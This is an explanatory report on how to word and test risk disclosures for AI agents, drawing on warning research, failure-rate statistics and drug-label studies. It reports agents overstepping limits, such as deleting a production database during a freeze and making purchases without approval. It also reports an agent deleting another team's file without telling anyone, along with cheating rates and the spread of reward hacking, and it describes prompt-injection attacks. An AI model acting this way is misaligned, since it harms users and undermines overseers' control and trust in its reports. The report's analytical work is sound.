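# Wording and testing risk disclosures for AI agents so that users read them correctly

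## What an agent disclosure says and what it means to read it correctly

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools, with limited step-by-step instruction. People use agents to answer email, tidy folders, write code and shop. Agents can fail, and developers warn users about this in notices, labels, permission prompts and documentation. A disclosure is any statement in which the developer or seller tells users what an agent can do or how it can fail.

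A disclosure works if its reader comes away with roughly the right idea of the risk. Some readers overestimate the risk, concluding for example that the agent will empty their bank account. Others underestimate it, concluding that somebody has already taken care of the problem. Researchers have studied this difficulty for decades with drug labels, chemical labels and product warnings, and a smaller set of experiments from 2025 and 2026 deals with AI disclosures directly.

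### How an agent's risks differ from a chatbot's

There is no single agreed definition of "agent", and the EU's AI Act does not define the term (*AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). In most descriptions, though, an agent is a system that acts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems that produce text or images for a person to review with agents, whose failures can do harm before anyone can step in.

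*Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) compares a chatbot that suggests flights with an agent that finds the cheapest flight, books it, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass. If the agent gets the date wrong, the user has a ticket for the wrong day rather than just a bad suggestion on the screen.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 695 documented incidents from two public databases to see what the people involved could have known, stopped or undone. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist during a two-hour conversation, which he could end by closing the window. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. Another user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean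 up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

These differences stem from autonomy, which is how much an agent does before it asks, informs or waits for its user. Wang and colleagues coded 453 of the incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high, and all 12 of their failure modes (recurring, describable ways of going wrong) appeared at both levels. So agents share the chatbot's faults but differ in how far a fault gets before a person sees it. The counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate because the databases include only reported incidents.

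The tools an agent has access to matter as much, including the accounts, files, payment methods and programs it can read from or act on. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot act, while one that can transfer cryptocurrency can do immediate and irreversible financial damage. The same model can therefore pose very different risks in two products, or in one product under two settings.

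That makes it important to distinguish hazard from risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, however often it does. Risk combines how likely a harm is in actual use with how severe it is.

The example from here on is an invented assistant that reads and sends its user's email and buys goods for up to $100 without asking. In its developer's tests, it made a wrong purchase or misdirected a message in 1 of 100 tasks. The hazard is its power to spend money and send messages. The risk combines the chance of a mistake with the harm each mistake does. If the user's tasks resemble the test tasks, that chance is 1 in 100 per task, or about one mistake every five weeks for a user who gives it 20 tasks a week. Someone who gives it only two tasks a week faces the same hazard but can expect a tenth as many mistakes.

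### Where users meet a disclosure

Disclosures come in several forms, and hardly anyone reads all of them.

The first disclosure about an agent is the launch notice. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the system experimental and recommended giving it only the access a task needs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*. Journalists and early adopters read such notices, but someone who signs up a year later probably never sees them.

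A standing banner, such as a line under the input box warning that the assistant can make mistakes, reaches every user in every session. It has room for about one sentence, and people soon stop looking at it.

A permission prompt interrupts a task to get the user's decision. It reaches the right reader, but at a moment when that reader wants to get on with something else. For example, Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that Cowork needs the user's explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file, which the user gives by selecting "Allow".

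On the settings page, users choose how much autonomy to grant the agent. Cowork has three modes, "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". Anthropic warns that nothing checks the agent's actions in "Skip all approvals", although the deletion prompt stays on. Only careful or curious users open this page, and the rest get the default. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that the default for its browser side panel is "Automatically approve".

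System cards are among the longest disclosures. They are technical documents that developers publish about a model and its safety tests. Their readers are mostly researchers, reporters and corporate buyers, who do not always learn much from them. Joshi complains of vague assurances about risk mitigation with no supporting evidence. Business customers may get a separate document. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) names security, legal, compliance and IT staff as its intended readers.

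For the person about to click "Allow", a failure rate that appears only in the system card might as well not exist.

### From seeing a warning to acting on it

Even a well-placed disclosure must pass through several stages before it affects a user's behavior. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his co-workers describe these stages in the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. In the version in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002), a source sends a message through a channel to a receiver. The stages within the receiver are attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and finally behavior. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes a later version that divides attention into switching attention to the warning and keeping it there. This version also includes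 the surroundings, such as the lighting, the other text on the label and the other people present.

Suppose the example assistant's disclosure mentions that it can spend up to $100 without asking. The user has to notice that line and pay attention long enough to read it. They have to understand that the money may be gone by the time they hear of the purchase, and believe the warning rather than dismiss it as something the lawyers wanted. They then have to apply it to their own card and shopping, a step that belongs mainly to motivation in C-HIP. Finally, they have to act on it, for example by lowering the limit or knowingly deciding to keep it.

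A reader can get through one of these stages and still fail at the next, for a different reason. *Hazard Communication* (Sattler, Lippy and Jordan, 1997), a review for the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes several such failures. Readers may drop a familiar message from short-term memory immediately. They may not find a message credible if it contradicts their beliefs. They may also accept a new and true message but not care enough to change anything.

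In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues review, 98% of participants noticed a warning attached to the file cabinet they were working with, but the result doesn't show how many understood the warning or acted on it. In another, participants complied more with a warning that included their own name than with one that did not, which suggests that recognizing that a warning applies to oneself is a separate step from noticing or understanding it.

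Even if each of the five stages loses 10% of the readers who reach it, only 59% end up acting. This calculation is simplified, because later stages affect earlier ones. For example, people who know a product well see less danger in it and are less likely to notice its warnings.

Warning researchers would ideally judge a warning by compliance, meaning whether people do what it tells them, but this measure suits agent disclosures poorly. It works for a solvent label because nearly everyone should wear the gloves. With an agent, a user can understand the 1 in 100 figure, still let the assistant reorder printer paper, and have read the disclosure correctly. Someone who refuses to use the assistant because they expect it to ruin them has misread the disclosure, even though they acted very cautiously. A developer who counted only cautious behavior would end up favoring whichever text frightened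 people most.

A developer needs to find out what risk users think they face after reading a disclosure. Drug regulators ask a related question when they test labels for comprehension and set pass marks. Asking users whether they like the text or find it clear is no substitute. Sattler and colleagues found that people often judge labels by subjective opinion, although studies of behavior are preferable.

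### Interpretation error

The gap between the risk a reader infers and the measured risk can be put as one number:

interpretation error = log₁₀(inferred risk / measured risk)

Both risks must refer to the same harm (here, a wrong purchase or misdirected message) and use the same unit (here, per task). A score of 0 means a correct reading, +1 a tenfold overestimate, and −1 a tenfold underestimate. Someone who puts the example assistant's risk at 2 in 100 scores +0.3.

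The logarithm is there because subtraction makes the error in an underestimate look too small. If the true risk is 1%, readers who guess 10% and 0.1% are both wrong by a factor of ten, but subtraction gives an error of nine percentage points for the first and less than one for the second.

Four invented readers of the example assistant's disclosure show how the measure behaves, and how it can mislead.

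| Reader | Inferred risk per task | Mistakes expected at 20 tasks a week | Interpretation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in 10 | 2 a week | +1.0 |
| Ben | 1 in 4 | 5 a week | +1.4 |
| Chloe | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 a year | −1.0 |
| Dev | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 every two years | −1.3 |

None of the four readers read the disclosure correctly, but their errors average about +0.02 because the positive and negative errors nearly cancel. Without the signs, the average is about 1.2, so a typical reader is off by a factor of roughly 15. A developer who reported only the signed average would ship this text. One who also reported how many readers erred in each direction, and by how much, would see two groups who need different corrections. More alarming wording would help Chloe and Dev but increase Ana's and Ben's errors.

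A precedent for measuring readers this way is *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), in which 418 people in the UK each judged 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. Because relying too much and relying too little can both do harm, the researchers scored people by the distance between their judgments and the AI's actual performance, not by how much they trusted it. They compared five introductions to the system. Only the one that exposed the model's limitations, by showing that a slight rotation or blur could swing its predictions, reliably affected calibration, and only in the case-by-case judgments. Participants' calibration did not steadily improve as they went through the 15 cases.

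Users of the example assistant would probably learn even less from experience. If its mistakes occur independently, a user has an 86% chance of seeing none in the first 15 tasks.

The measure can't score a reader who answers "never", because zero has no logarithm, so a tester has to count those readers separately. They may well be the ones who most need the disclosure. The measure also covers only likelihood, not severity.

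Judging whether users read a disclosure correctly also requires a measured risk to compare their reading against, which current disclosures seldom supply in a usable form. Anthropic describes the chances of an attack on Cowork as "non-zero", and OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent cautions that its safeguards do not eliminate all risks. Both statements would be true whether the risk was 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. Anthropic does give a figure for its browser agent: fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in internal tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads to turn it against its user. But this is a rate per attack, and users can't work out their overall risk from it because they don't know how many of the pages their agent visits contain an attack.

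Readers' understanding has to be compared with the agent's measured risk rather than with the developer's text. The text can be wrong, and then someone who understands it perfectly will still be mistaken about the agent. For example, OpenAI had assured users that its earlier agent Operator required their confirmation. Joshi recounts that when a user asked Operator to find the nearby grocery store with the cheapest eggs, it bought a dozen for $31 without approval.

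### What each error costs

Ben expects five mistakes a week, so he either turns the assistant off or checks everything it does. At two minutes a task, checking takes 40 minutes a week, or three hours and 20 minutes for every real mistake he catches. Joshi argues more generally that constant monitoring and repeated approvals weaken the main reason for having an agent.

Dev expects a mistake every two years but will get about ten a year, so he takes no precautions, such as checking the sent folder or lowering the spending limit. He will probably bear the losses. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for messages sent and purchases made on their behalf. In November 2026, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reported that major US banks were telling customers they are on their own if an agent gets hacked or makes a mistake.

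Equal scores in opposite directions do not mean equal harm. If every mistake were a wrong purchase at the full $100, Ben's checking would be worth his time only if he valued it at less than $30 an hour, and Dev's carelessness would cost about $1,000 a year. The harm from a misdirected message has no such limit. The message might be a lunch invitation, but if it contained somebody's medical results, Ben's 40 minutes of checking a week would seem well spent.

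## From developers' test results to a risk figure a user can apply

Ben is too cautious and Dev too careless only if the example assistant really fails in 1 of 100 tasks. A developer's tests give only the number of failures in a set of test runs, but a user wants to know how often the agent will fail on their own tasks over a period they can picture, and how bad the failures will be. Answering that requires converting failures per test run into failures per real task, then into the chance of a failure in a month of use, and finally estimating severity.

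### From test runs to real tasks

Suppose the developer ran the assistant on 2,000 test tasks and counted 20 failures. The failure rate is 1%, but another 2,000 runs would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval, the standard way to express that uncertainty, runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%. One failure in 100 runs would also give a rate of 1%, but with an interval from 0.03% to 5.4%. So the developer should publish the number of runs along with the rate.

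A user's risk also depends on their mix of tasks. Say 1,600 of the runs were email tasks, with 8 misdirected messages (0.5%), and 400 were shopping tasks, with 12 wrong purchases (3%). A user who gives the assistant 16 email tasks and 4 shopping tasks a week has the same mix as the test and faces the same 1% risk per task. A user with 4 email tasks and 16 shopping tasks faces 2.5%. Separate rates for email and shopping would let both users work out their own risk.

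The developer also has to test the product people will use. In browser tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards. A user of the safeguarded product who has read the 8.0% figure will overestimate the attack success rate almost sixfold.

A measured failure rate includes only the failures that are detected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its test runs and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. If the example developer's checks catch four in five failures, the measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%.

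### From one task to four weeks of use

If every task has the same chance p of failing, and tasks fail independently of one another, the chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. That gives two figures for a period of use:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

expected number of failures = p × n

A user who gives the assistant 20 tasks a week gives it 80 in four weeks. If each task has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in that time is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%, and the expected number of failures is 0.8. The two figures differ because some users have more than one failure. About 45% of users have none in the four weeks, 36% have exactly one, and 19% have two or more.

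| Tasks per week | Tasks in four weeks | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 80 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 400 | 98% | 4 |

A user who runs 20 tasks a week and reads a per-task risk of "1%" as the chance of any trouble in four weeks underestimates that chance by a factor of 55, an interpretation error of −1.7.

### When failures cluster

Tasks don't always fail independently. An agent may misdirect the same message every week for a user with two contacts named Maria, but never for a user with only one. In an extreme case, every task fails for 1 user in 100 and no task fails for the other 99. The rate is still 1% per task and the average is still 0.8 failures per user in four weeks, but only 1% of users see any failure. This kind of clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it lowers the chance that a user sees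 at least one. A developer who doesn't know how failures cluster can therefore report the expected number with more confidence than that chance, although the expected number is an average and may describe few actual users.

Successful attacks show some clustering in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports results from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Against the older Claude Fable 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 8.6% of the time. The measured figure was 6.5%, presumably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

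Dependence can also raise the failure rate itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat get accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, but only 2% of the rest did. A developer who tests an agent in isolation could badly underestimate how often it fails in a team.

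The developer may replace the agent's underlying model partway through the month, so a published rate needs to include the model version and a date.

### How bad the failures are

If the user's 80 tasks match the tested mix, the user can expect an average of 0.48 wrong purchases and 0.32 misdirected messages in four weeks. The $100 limit per purchase caps the average loss from wrong purchases at $48, before any refunds. The harm from a misdirected message has no such cap, so the developer has to grade each failure individually.

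*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts and grades them by harm. The four grades are negligible (no real damage), minor (a recoverable loss), significant (a real cost to recover) and severe (irreversible or critical harm). An AI classifier graded 3.4% of the reports as severe. A developer can use the scale but not the percentage, because the reports are unverified and people choose which incidents to post about.

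Suppose one of the 20 test failures was severe, such as sending medical results to a stranger. The estimated rate of severe failures is then 1 in 2,000 tasks, or about once every two years for a user with 20 tasks a week. People most want a number for severe failures, but an estimate based on a single event is very imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 360 tasks to 1 in 79,000, or from three times a year to once in 76 years for this user.

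### When the tests found no failure

A developer who saw no severe failures at all might be tempted to call the risk zero. If the true rate is p, though, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which can be quite high for a small p. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that fails in 1% of runs, like the example assistant, would get through 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20. A developer needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of "less than 1 in 1,000", and about 30,000 to support "less than 1 in 10,000".

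According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, up to 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable.

The attacks tested probably weren't a random sample of those a user will face, and attackers adapt. After 6,000 injection attempts had failed in one case, Willison (2026) warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. By the rule of three, 6,000 failed attempts put the success rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for further attempts of the same kind.

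### Rates from tests that provoke failure

Many published rates come from tests in which somebody attacks the agent or gives it an opportunity to cheat. Like Anthropic's rate per attack for its browser agent, such a rate needs another factor before it applies to ordinary use:

failures per task = chance that a task contains the provocation × chance that the agent then fails

(This leaves out failures that nobody provoked, like most of the example assistant's.)

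The chance that the agent then fails can take very different values for a single model. All of these follow from Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1:

| Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Chance that an attacker succeeds in one attempt on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| 1.0% | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on that benchmark |
| 4.1% | Chance within 15 attempts when the agent operates a computer's screen |
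| 2.05% | Share of successful attempts by an adaptive attacker in coding tasks, with extra safeguards |
| 9.26% | Share of successful attempts by the same attacker without those safeguards |
| 45% | Share of 40 coding scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, with extra safeguards |
| 78% | Share of the same 40 scenarios without those safeguards |

A salesperson could correctly cite 0.1% and a critic 78%. The coding tests are deliberately harsh. Gray Swan trained the attacking program against earlier Claude models on the same 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

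Rates also change when the test changes. The Decoder reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on one version of Gray Swan's benchmark. The figure was 4.8% in Anthropic's September card, which used nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they score too close to perfect for the tests to reveal much. So a very low rate may just reflect an easy test.

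OpenAI instead publishes its injection results as a robustness score. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against injections in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about 1 in 35 succeeded. The model's 99.99% score against direct attacks matters less for an agent that reads email and web pages.

VentureBeat found no published injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models in mid-2026. However, the card from Google's rival Anthropic lists Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, against 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The comparison is imperfect because the companies' models may have run with different safeguards.

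Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat when nobody is attacking them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

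In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

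The published cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is a mean over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but users don't meet the scenarios in equal numbers, so the rate doesn't show that the model cheats on most of what people ask it to do. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and a user who never gave it that kind of task would see no cheating. If 1 in 50 of a user's tasks offered a similar shortcut, a cheating rate of 8% on those tasks would mean cheating on 0.16% of all the user's tasks. The 1 in 50 is a guess that a developer would have to replace with a measurement.

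### How often an agent meets an attack

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) made such a measurement for prompt injection on websites. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, they searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They also had 13 models summarize pages containing injections. The models complied in 0.2% to 1.1% of cases when the input preserved the page's structure, and in up to 8% when smaller models got plain text.

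Suppose the example assistant opens ten web pages per task, or 800 in four weeks, and follows 1% of the injections it meets. The expected number of successful injections is

800 × 8/1,000,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00006

or about 1 in 16,000 for the four weeks. With the 8% compliance rate, it is about 1 in 2,000. Either way, the user is far more likely to suffer from one of the assistant's ordinary mistakes, at 55%.

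This estimate could be too high, since many of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found would do a user little harm. Some make an AI system return random numbers, and others are site owners' attempts to protect their content. The estimate could also be too low, because the researchers searched for known phrases and would have missed unfamiliar wording. Agents also don't visit a random sample of the web, and criminals have an incentive to put injections where agents spend money. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

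Most importantly, the estimate leaves out email. As Anthropic notes, an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If one hostile email reached the example assistant every four weeks and 1% of such emails worked, the risk over four weeks would be 1 in 100, more than 150 times the web estimate. A developer of an email agent therefore needs to measure how often hostile emails reach it.

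### What developers publish

Most developers publish much less than Anthropic does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (eight per agent). The gaps were largest for business workflow agents (66% of fields) and browser agents (60%), compared with 44% for chat-based agents.

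Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations of their own. For the other agents, a reader could at best find tests of the underlying model. Those tests are a poor substitute because, the researchers argue, safety also depends on the agent's planning, tools and memory. The researchers found no safety evaluation specific to Perplexity's browser agent Comet, which was among the most autonomous agents in the index.

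Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, but an empty field in the index doesn't prove that a developer ran no tests. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries and received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. A completed field may not contain a usable rate, because the index also covers measures such as sandboxing and bug bounties.

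### What to write when there is no rate

A developer that doesn't know how often an error happens should say so. "We have not measured how often this happens" is more honest than "the assistant may occasionally make mistakes", because "occasionally" implies that the developer has measured the frequency. The developer can still state facts that don't depend on a rate, such as the $100 limit.

If the developer has seen no failures in its tests, it can give the number of runs and the upper bound on the failure rate: "We saw no payments to the wrong person in 300 test tasks, but that is too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 100." If the developer has measured the failure rate only under attack, the disclosure should say so and add that the rate in everyday use is unknown. Complaints are a weak replacement for tests because many users never notice a misdirected message or never report it, so dividing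 complaints by the number of tasks gives at best a minimum rate.

The better solution is for the developer to check a random sample of real tasks, with users' permission. This would remove the doubt about whether the test tasks resemble everyday ones. If the developer found no severe failures in 3,000 real tasks, it could put the severe failure rate below about 1 in 1,000.

A first draft of the risk statement for the example assistant might read: "In our latest tests, the assistant made a wrong purchase or sent a message to the wrong person in 20 of 2,000 tasks. If you give it 20 similar tasks a week, it will probably make about ten such mistakes a year, and probably more if you use it mostly for shopping. We have not measured how often hidden instructions in emails or web pages mislead it in everyday use."

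## How people read words, percentages and frequencies

The draft risk statement for the example assistant is three sentences long and includes several numbers. A developer with room for only one line will be tempted to replace it with a verbal descriptor, a word such as "common" or "rare" that stands for a range of probabilities.

In 1998 the European Commission recommended five words for describing how often side effects occur, each with its own frequency band, for use in the leaflets in medicine packs. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of the research on these words, lists the bands. The last column of this table applies them to an agent that gets 20 tasks a week.

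| Word | Patients affected | The same rate in agent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | Two a week or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | One every five weeks to two a week |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | One a year to one every five weeks |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | One every ten years to one a year |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Less than one every ten years |

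A rate exactly on a border belongs to the higher band, so the example assistant's mistakes, at 1 in 100 tasks, are "common". If the developer had counted 19 failures in 2,000 runs instead of 20, the mistakes would be "uncommon". The confidence interval around the rate, from 0.6% to 1.5%, includes rates in both bands. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) compares several scales that use other words, including one by Calman that labels risks of 1 in 100 to 1 in 999 "moderate".

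### What readers take "common" and "rare" to mean

Readers interpret the Commission's words correctly only if they know the bands or guess them. Knapp, Raynor and Berry, in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients*, tested this on 120 people in Leeds who were taking statins after heart surgery or a heart attack. Each patient read a short statement about one side effect of their own medicine. Of those given constipation, half read that it was "common" and half that it occurred in 2.5% of people. Of those given pancreatitis, half read that it was "rare" and half that it occurred in 0.04%, with "4 in 10,000" in brackets. The patients then estimated their own chance of getting the side effect and could look back at the text while they answered.

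The last column below gives the interpretation error, calculated from each group's mean estimate and the actual rate.

| What patients read | Actual rate | Mean estimate | Interpretation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Common" | 2.5% | 34.2% | +1.1 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 8.1% | +0.5 |
| "Rare" | 0.04% | 18.0% | +2.7 |
| 0.04% | 0.04% | 2.1% | +1.7 |

Patients who read the word "rare" overestimated the risk 450-fold. Patients who read a number were much more accurate, but they still overestimated the risk of constipation threefold and the risk of pancreatitis more than fiftyfold.

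The remaining errors among patients given numbers are probably less serious than they look. Each group had about 30 patients, so a single guess of 62% would have raised the mean to 2.1% even if the other 29 had answered 0.04%. The patients had also been on their statin for a median of six months and were estimating their own chance, so some may have had reasons to give a figure different from the average. Neither point explains the gap between words and numbers, since both applied to all the groups.

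Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomized trials, including this one, with 19 comparisons between words and numbers. Compared with numbers, words raised readers' mean estimate of the risk by about 32 percentage points for "very common" side effects, 35 for "common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". People who read numbers also overestimated the risk, and only 9% to 50% of them gave the correct figure in the trials that reported this. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, and nine used imaginary prescriptions, so the effect may be larger or smaller for other readers. It is hard to doubt that words raise estimates, though, because all but one of the comparisons showed a significant difference.

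The Commission may have attached the wrong percentage bands to its words, but changing the bands might not be enough to prevent misreading. Knapp and colleagues suggest that "common" might suit risks of 10% to 50%, and "very common" anything higher, though they want more research first. These bands would leave no word for the example assistant's risk. Büchter and colleagues doubt that any word can convey a low frequency, and cite a study in which people put even "rarely" at 7.5% and "almost never" at 9.9%. Estimates also vary widely between readers, so a word could still mislead most people even if their average estimate were correct.

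A developer might try to choose a word for a risk by asking people what they would call its rate. Cheung, Wee and colleagues (2010) did this with 240 cancer and arthritis patients in Singapore for *Risk communication in clinical trials*. For a rate of 1 in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the official term, "uncommon". For 1 in 4,000, more chose "uncommon" (34%) than "rare" (24%).

People may call a risk of 1 in 200 "common", but statin patients who read "common" estimated the risk at 1 in 3. These findings come from two studies with different participants and tasks, but they suggest that readers don't recover the original number when it is replaced with a word. Asking people to name a rate would therefore show a developer which word sounds natural, but not what rate other readers will infer from it.

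### Whether the wording changes decisions

In the trials that Büchter and colleagues pooled, people who read numbers were more willing to take the drug than people who read words. On a six-point scale, numbers raised willingness by 1.45 points for very common side effects, 0.90 for common ones and 0.39 for rare ones. The trials measured stated intentions straight after reading, and none tracked what people did later.

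Cheung and colleagues told patients about a trial of an imaginary painkiller, giving its side effects as frequencies, percentages or words, and found no effect on their willingness to join. About a third of each group was willing (35%, 33% and 36%). The study could have missed a modest effect, because each group had only about 80 patients, who answered yes or no. Still, the evidence that wording changes decisions is weaker than the evidence that it changes estimates.

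The pooled result gives sellers a commercial reason to use numbers, since people who overestimate a risk may not buy. It doesn't show that numbers lead to better decisions. Some of the people who turned a drug down after reading its risk described in words might have turned it down even if they had understood the risk perfectly.

### Words and numbers together

European guidelines now combine a word with a frequency, as in "common (may affect up to 1 in 10 people)". This looks like a safe compromise that a developer might want to copy.

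In *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets...*, Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017) showed the combined wording to 1,003 adults in England and asked how likely they would be to get the side effect themselves. For a "common" side effect, which the text put at no more than 1 in 10, 45.0% answered "likely" or "very likely". The share was 51.9% for "very common", 8.1% for "uncommon", 5.8% for "rare" and 4.1% for "very rare".

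The example assistant's failure rate is exactly where the sharp fall between "common" and "uncommon" occurs. If agent users respond similarly, a difference of one failure in the developer's test could determine whether about 1 in 12 or almost 1 in 2 of them expect trouble.

The survey had no group that saw numbers alone, so it can't show what the word added. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies, describes a trial with 339 people that compared numbers alone with numbers plus the word. Adding the word to the numerical band raised readers' estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, and the increase was significant for four of them. Changing "will affect" to "may affect" made no material difference.

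The band itself is part of the problem, because "up to 1 in 10" covers both a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in 11. Yang and colleagues describe another trial, with 134 people, in which exact frequencies led to more accurate estimates than bands did for two of four side effects and for the overall risk. A developer who has measured a risk of 1 in 100 has no reason to report a band instead.

Verbal descriptors are still useful for dividing a long list of side effects into manageable groups. Knapp and colleagues point out that a column of percentages with three or four decimal places would put many patients off reading. A list of 20 known failure modes for an agent presents the same problem. Headings such as "Most frequent" and "Less frequent" would sort the list without assigning a probability, and each item could have its own number.

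### Relative risk and the 1995 pill warning

A number can mislead as badly as a word if it compares two risks without giving either. A relative risk is the ratio of one risk to another, while an absolute risk is how often the harm occurs.

In 1995, media reports and letters to British doctors warned that third-generation contraceptive pills increased the risk of blood clots by 100%. Büchter and colleagues put the absolute increase at 0.014 percentage points, which means a rise from about 14 to 28 cases per 100,000 women, or roughly one extra case per 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed.

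The 100% figure was correct but did not show how large the risk had been to begin with, so a woman who thought clots affected 1 in 50 users would have concluded that they affected 1 in 25 users of the new pills.

Relative figures can also exaggerate benefits. Moore and colleagues describe a study in which patients with high blood pressure hardly ever refused treatment when they saw its benefit as a relative reduction in risk. When they saw the same benefit as an absolute reduction, 23% refused.

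This matters for agents because developers like to announce improvements in relative terms. Suppose an update to the example assistant "cuts wrong purchases by a third". For a user with four shopping tasks a week, a cut from 3% to 2% means about two fewer wrong purchases a year. If the rate had started at 0.03%, the same announcement would mean one fewer every 50 years or so. A developer can keep the comparison if it also gives both absolute rates, as in "from 3 in 100 shopping tasks to 2 in 100".

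### Natural frequencies and a constant denominator

A natural frequency is a count of cases out of a stated group, such as 10 of 1,000 tasks. That means the same as 1%, but people find natural frequencies easier to calculate with than percentages. Cheung and colleagues call the evidence for this strong.

The example assistant fails in 0.5% of email tasks and 3% of shopping tasks. A reader who wants the overall risk may add these to get 3.5% or average them to get 1.75%. Both answers are wrong because neither accounts for most tasks being email. With counts, the reader only needs to add. Of 1,000 tasks, the assistant fails in 4 of the 800 email tasks and 6 of the 200 shopping tasks, or 10 in 1,000 overall.

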